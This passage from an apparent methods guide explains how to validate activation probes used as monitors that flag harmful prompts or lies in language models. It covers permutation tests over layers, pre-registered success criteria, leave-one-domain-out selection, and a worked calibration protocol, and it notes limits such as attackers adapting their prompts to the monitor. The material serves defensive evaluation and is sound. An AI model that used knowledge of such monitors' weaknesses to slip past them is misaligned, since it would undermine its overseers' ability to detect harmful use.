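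It is more efficient to record only the best layer's score in each shuffle and compare the real best score with these best scores. This accounts for the similarity between layers, which Holm's method ignores, and 200 shuffles are enough. Choosing the layer inside the shuffled procedure has the same advantage, because the whole sweep then produces one score and one p-value.

### Success criteria written in advance

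None of these calculations can correct for a developer who decides what counts as success after seeing the results. Writing the criteria down beforehand prevents this and takes almost no effort.

Before running the random-direction baselines, Yen decided that the probe would have to beat them on at least half of the 21 layers to support the claim that most layers had a transferable signal. The probe beat them on two layers in one comparison and one layer in the other, before correction, so Yen rejected the claim. Without that rule, Yen could easily have reported the AUROC of 0.98 on layer 28 as the main finding.

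*Train Once, Transfer Where?*, published in November 2026, set decision rules for 16 evaluations and reported which ones it met. One rule required a rank correlation of at least 0.50 to support an explanation for why some probes transfer badly between models. The observed correlation was 0.01, and the paper dropped both the explanation and the method based on it. Another rule tested the prediction that the advantage of difference-of-means probes would shrink with more training data on at least three of four tasks. The advantage did not shrink significantly on any of them, and on one task it grew by 0.041. The paper met other criteria, including one for how performance should change as the probes relied less on low-variance directions.

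The failed predictions make the successful ones more credible, because they show that the rules could fail. The researchers also disclose that they chose the best-performing combination of methods after seeing the results. The rules are weaker evidence than a public registration would be, since most come from the researchers' own experiment logs and some appear only in paraphrase. The final set of rules is better documented, because the researchers committed it to version control before running the corresponding tests.

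A criterion has to specify how the developer will choose the layer. Kamiński and colleagues set their criterion in advance, but four of the six models met it under one rule for choosing layers and all six met it under another. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* avoided the problem by reading every model at 60% of its depth, which leaves no layer to select but may miss a better one.

### Validating on shifted data

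A developer who expects deployment data to differ from the training data can make the validation data differ too. In leave-one-domain-out selection, the developer trains each configuration on all domains but one, scores it on the missing domain, and repeats this for every domain. A domain can be a dataset, a type of attack or a way of inducing lies. The developer then picks the configuration with the best average score. If a layer's score depends on a formatting quirk that is absent from one domain, the score will drop there, whereas the quirk would raise it on an ordinary validation set.

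Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) studied image classifiers that have to handle kinds of images they weren't trained on, such as sketches after training on photographs. They argued that a method for training such classifiers is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because a developer can't use the new images to choose them. When they put the same effort into tuning every method, ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods.

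*Train Once, Transfer Where?* shows that tuning a probe on data from its training collection can make it less accurate on other data. The study trained logistic probes on one collection of harmful and harmless requests, chose their penalty by cross-validation on that collection, and tested them on XSTest. When the training set grew from 50 to 200 examples, the AUROC on XSTest fell from 0.979 to 0.958, with a drop in all six models. With more data, cross-validation had selected weaker penalties, which suited the training collection but not XSTest. The AUROC of difference-of-means probes, which have no penalty to tune, stayed at 0.980.

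Leave-one-domain-out selection doesn't always choose better than validation on held-out images from the training domains. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, it did somewhat worse. Every candidate has to train without one of the domains, and the method can't expose a shortcut present in all of them.

A developer can also overfit to the validation domains when there are only a few of them. Suppose 80 layers are equally good on average, but each layer's AUROC varies between domains with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the correlation between layers is 0.8. The highest-scoring layer's average AUROC will be about 0.05 too high with three domains and about 0.025 too high with 12. Adding more examples from the same domains barely helps, because the variation is between domains.

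The winner was chosen by its average score, so an unbiased estimate of its performance requires domains that were not used to choose it. With nesting, the developer sets aside one domain, runs leave-one-domain-out selection on the rest, and scores the winner on the domain set aside.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a team wants to build a probe for a model with 80 layers. The team has 600 labelled examples from 12 scenarios, with 25 harmful prompts and 25 benign ones per scenario. It also has one benign conversation from each of 4,000 real users, and wants to flag at most 1% of such conversations. The team randomly divides the users into a calibration half and a check half. A colleague outside the team keeps the check half.

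| Step | Labelled scenarios | Benign traffic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the rules | None | None | Dated document |
| 2. Estimate performance | All 12, with one set aside at a time | Calibration half | Scores on 12 unseen scenarios |
| 3. Choose and train the final probe | All 12 | None | Frozen configuration, except for the threshold |
| 4. Set the threshold | None | Calibration half | Frozen monitor |
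| 5. Check false alarms | None | Check half, once | Measured false positive rate |

The team writes down its selection rules. It fixes the pooling rule and lists 240 candidates, from 80 layers and three penalty strengths. It will select the candidate with the highest AUROC, computed within each held-out scenario and then averaged over scenarios. Ties go to the stronger penalty, then the earlier layer. The team scores within scenarios because the harmful and benign prompts in a scenario share a style. Comparing harmful scenario prompts with real traffic would be closer to deployment, but it could reward a probe for recognising the style of the written scenarios.

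The document also sets criteria for release. The lower end of the 95% interval for AUROC must be above 0.80, and the monitor must detect at least half of the harmful prompts on average. If 30 or more of the 2,000 check conversations trigger an alarm, the team will stop, because a true alarm rate of 1% would produce that many alarms only about 2% of the time.

To estimate performance, the team sets aside one scenario and runs leave-one-scenario-out selection on the other 11. It retrains the winner on those 11, sets a provisional threshold on the calibration half, and scores the monitor on the scenario set aside. Repeating this for all 12 scenarios requires training 12 × (11 × 240 + 1) = 31,692 probes. At a tenth of a second each, that takes just under an hour on one processor core.

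The team then repeats the procedure 199 times, shuffling the labels within each scenario each time. This takes about a week on one core, or five and a half hours on 32. Since every repeat includes the choice of layer, the test produces one p-value and needs no correction across layers.

The team could instead have set aside three scenarios as a test set. But if the AUROC varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.08, the 95% confidence interval for the mean AUROC would be ±0.20 with three scenarios and ±0.05 with 12.

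To choose the final probe, the team runs leave-one-scenario-out selection again, this time on all 12 scenarios, and trains the winning configuration on all 600 examples. The team then freezes the layer, penalty and weights.

The team uses the 13th-highest score in the calibration half as the threshold, which allows 12 alarms among 2,000 conversations. With a sample of this size, there is about a 4% chance that the true false positive rate exceeds 1%. Before setting the threshold, someone should read the highest-scoring conversations to confirm that they are benign. Five unnoticed attacks among them would take up five of the 12 permitted alarms and make the threshold too high.

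**Check false alarms.** The colleague runs the frozen monitor on the check half and reports the number of alarms. The team then publishes the results, which might look like this:

| Published number | Value | 95% interval | Independent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC on unseen scenarios | 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.93 | 12 scenarios |
| Harmful prompts detected | 62% | 49% to 75% | 12 scenarios |
| Ordinary conversations flagged | 0.75% (15 of 2,000) | 0.4% to 1.2% | 2,000 users |
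| Permutation test | p = 0.005 | | 199 shuffles |

The first two intervals are based on the variation between scenarios, with standard deviations of 0.08 for AUROC and 20 points for detection. Treating the 600 examples as independent would make the AUROC interval about half as wide. Even the wider intervals are approximate, because the 12 probes share most of their training data. The team also publishes all 12 scenario scores so that readers can see whether the monitor fails badly on any of them.

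It also reports how often the procedure chose each layer and what share of benign scenario prompts the monitor flagged. If that share is nearly as high as the detection rate, the monitor is mostly recognising written scenarios.

The winning configuration's selection score from the third step is also worth publishing, clearly labelled. If it was 0.90, the difference from 0.88 is an estimate of the selection optimism. The two scores are comparable because both come from probes trained on 11 scenarios and scored on the twelfth.

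The protocol can't measure performance on attacks unlike any of the 12 scenarios, or against people who adapt their prompts to the monitor. The false positive rate also stops applying once ordinary traffic changes. If the check fails and the team alters the probe in response, the check half becomes validation data, and the team will need conversations from new users for the next attempt.
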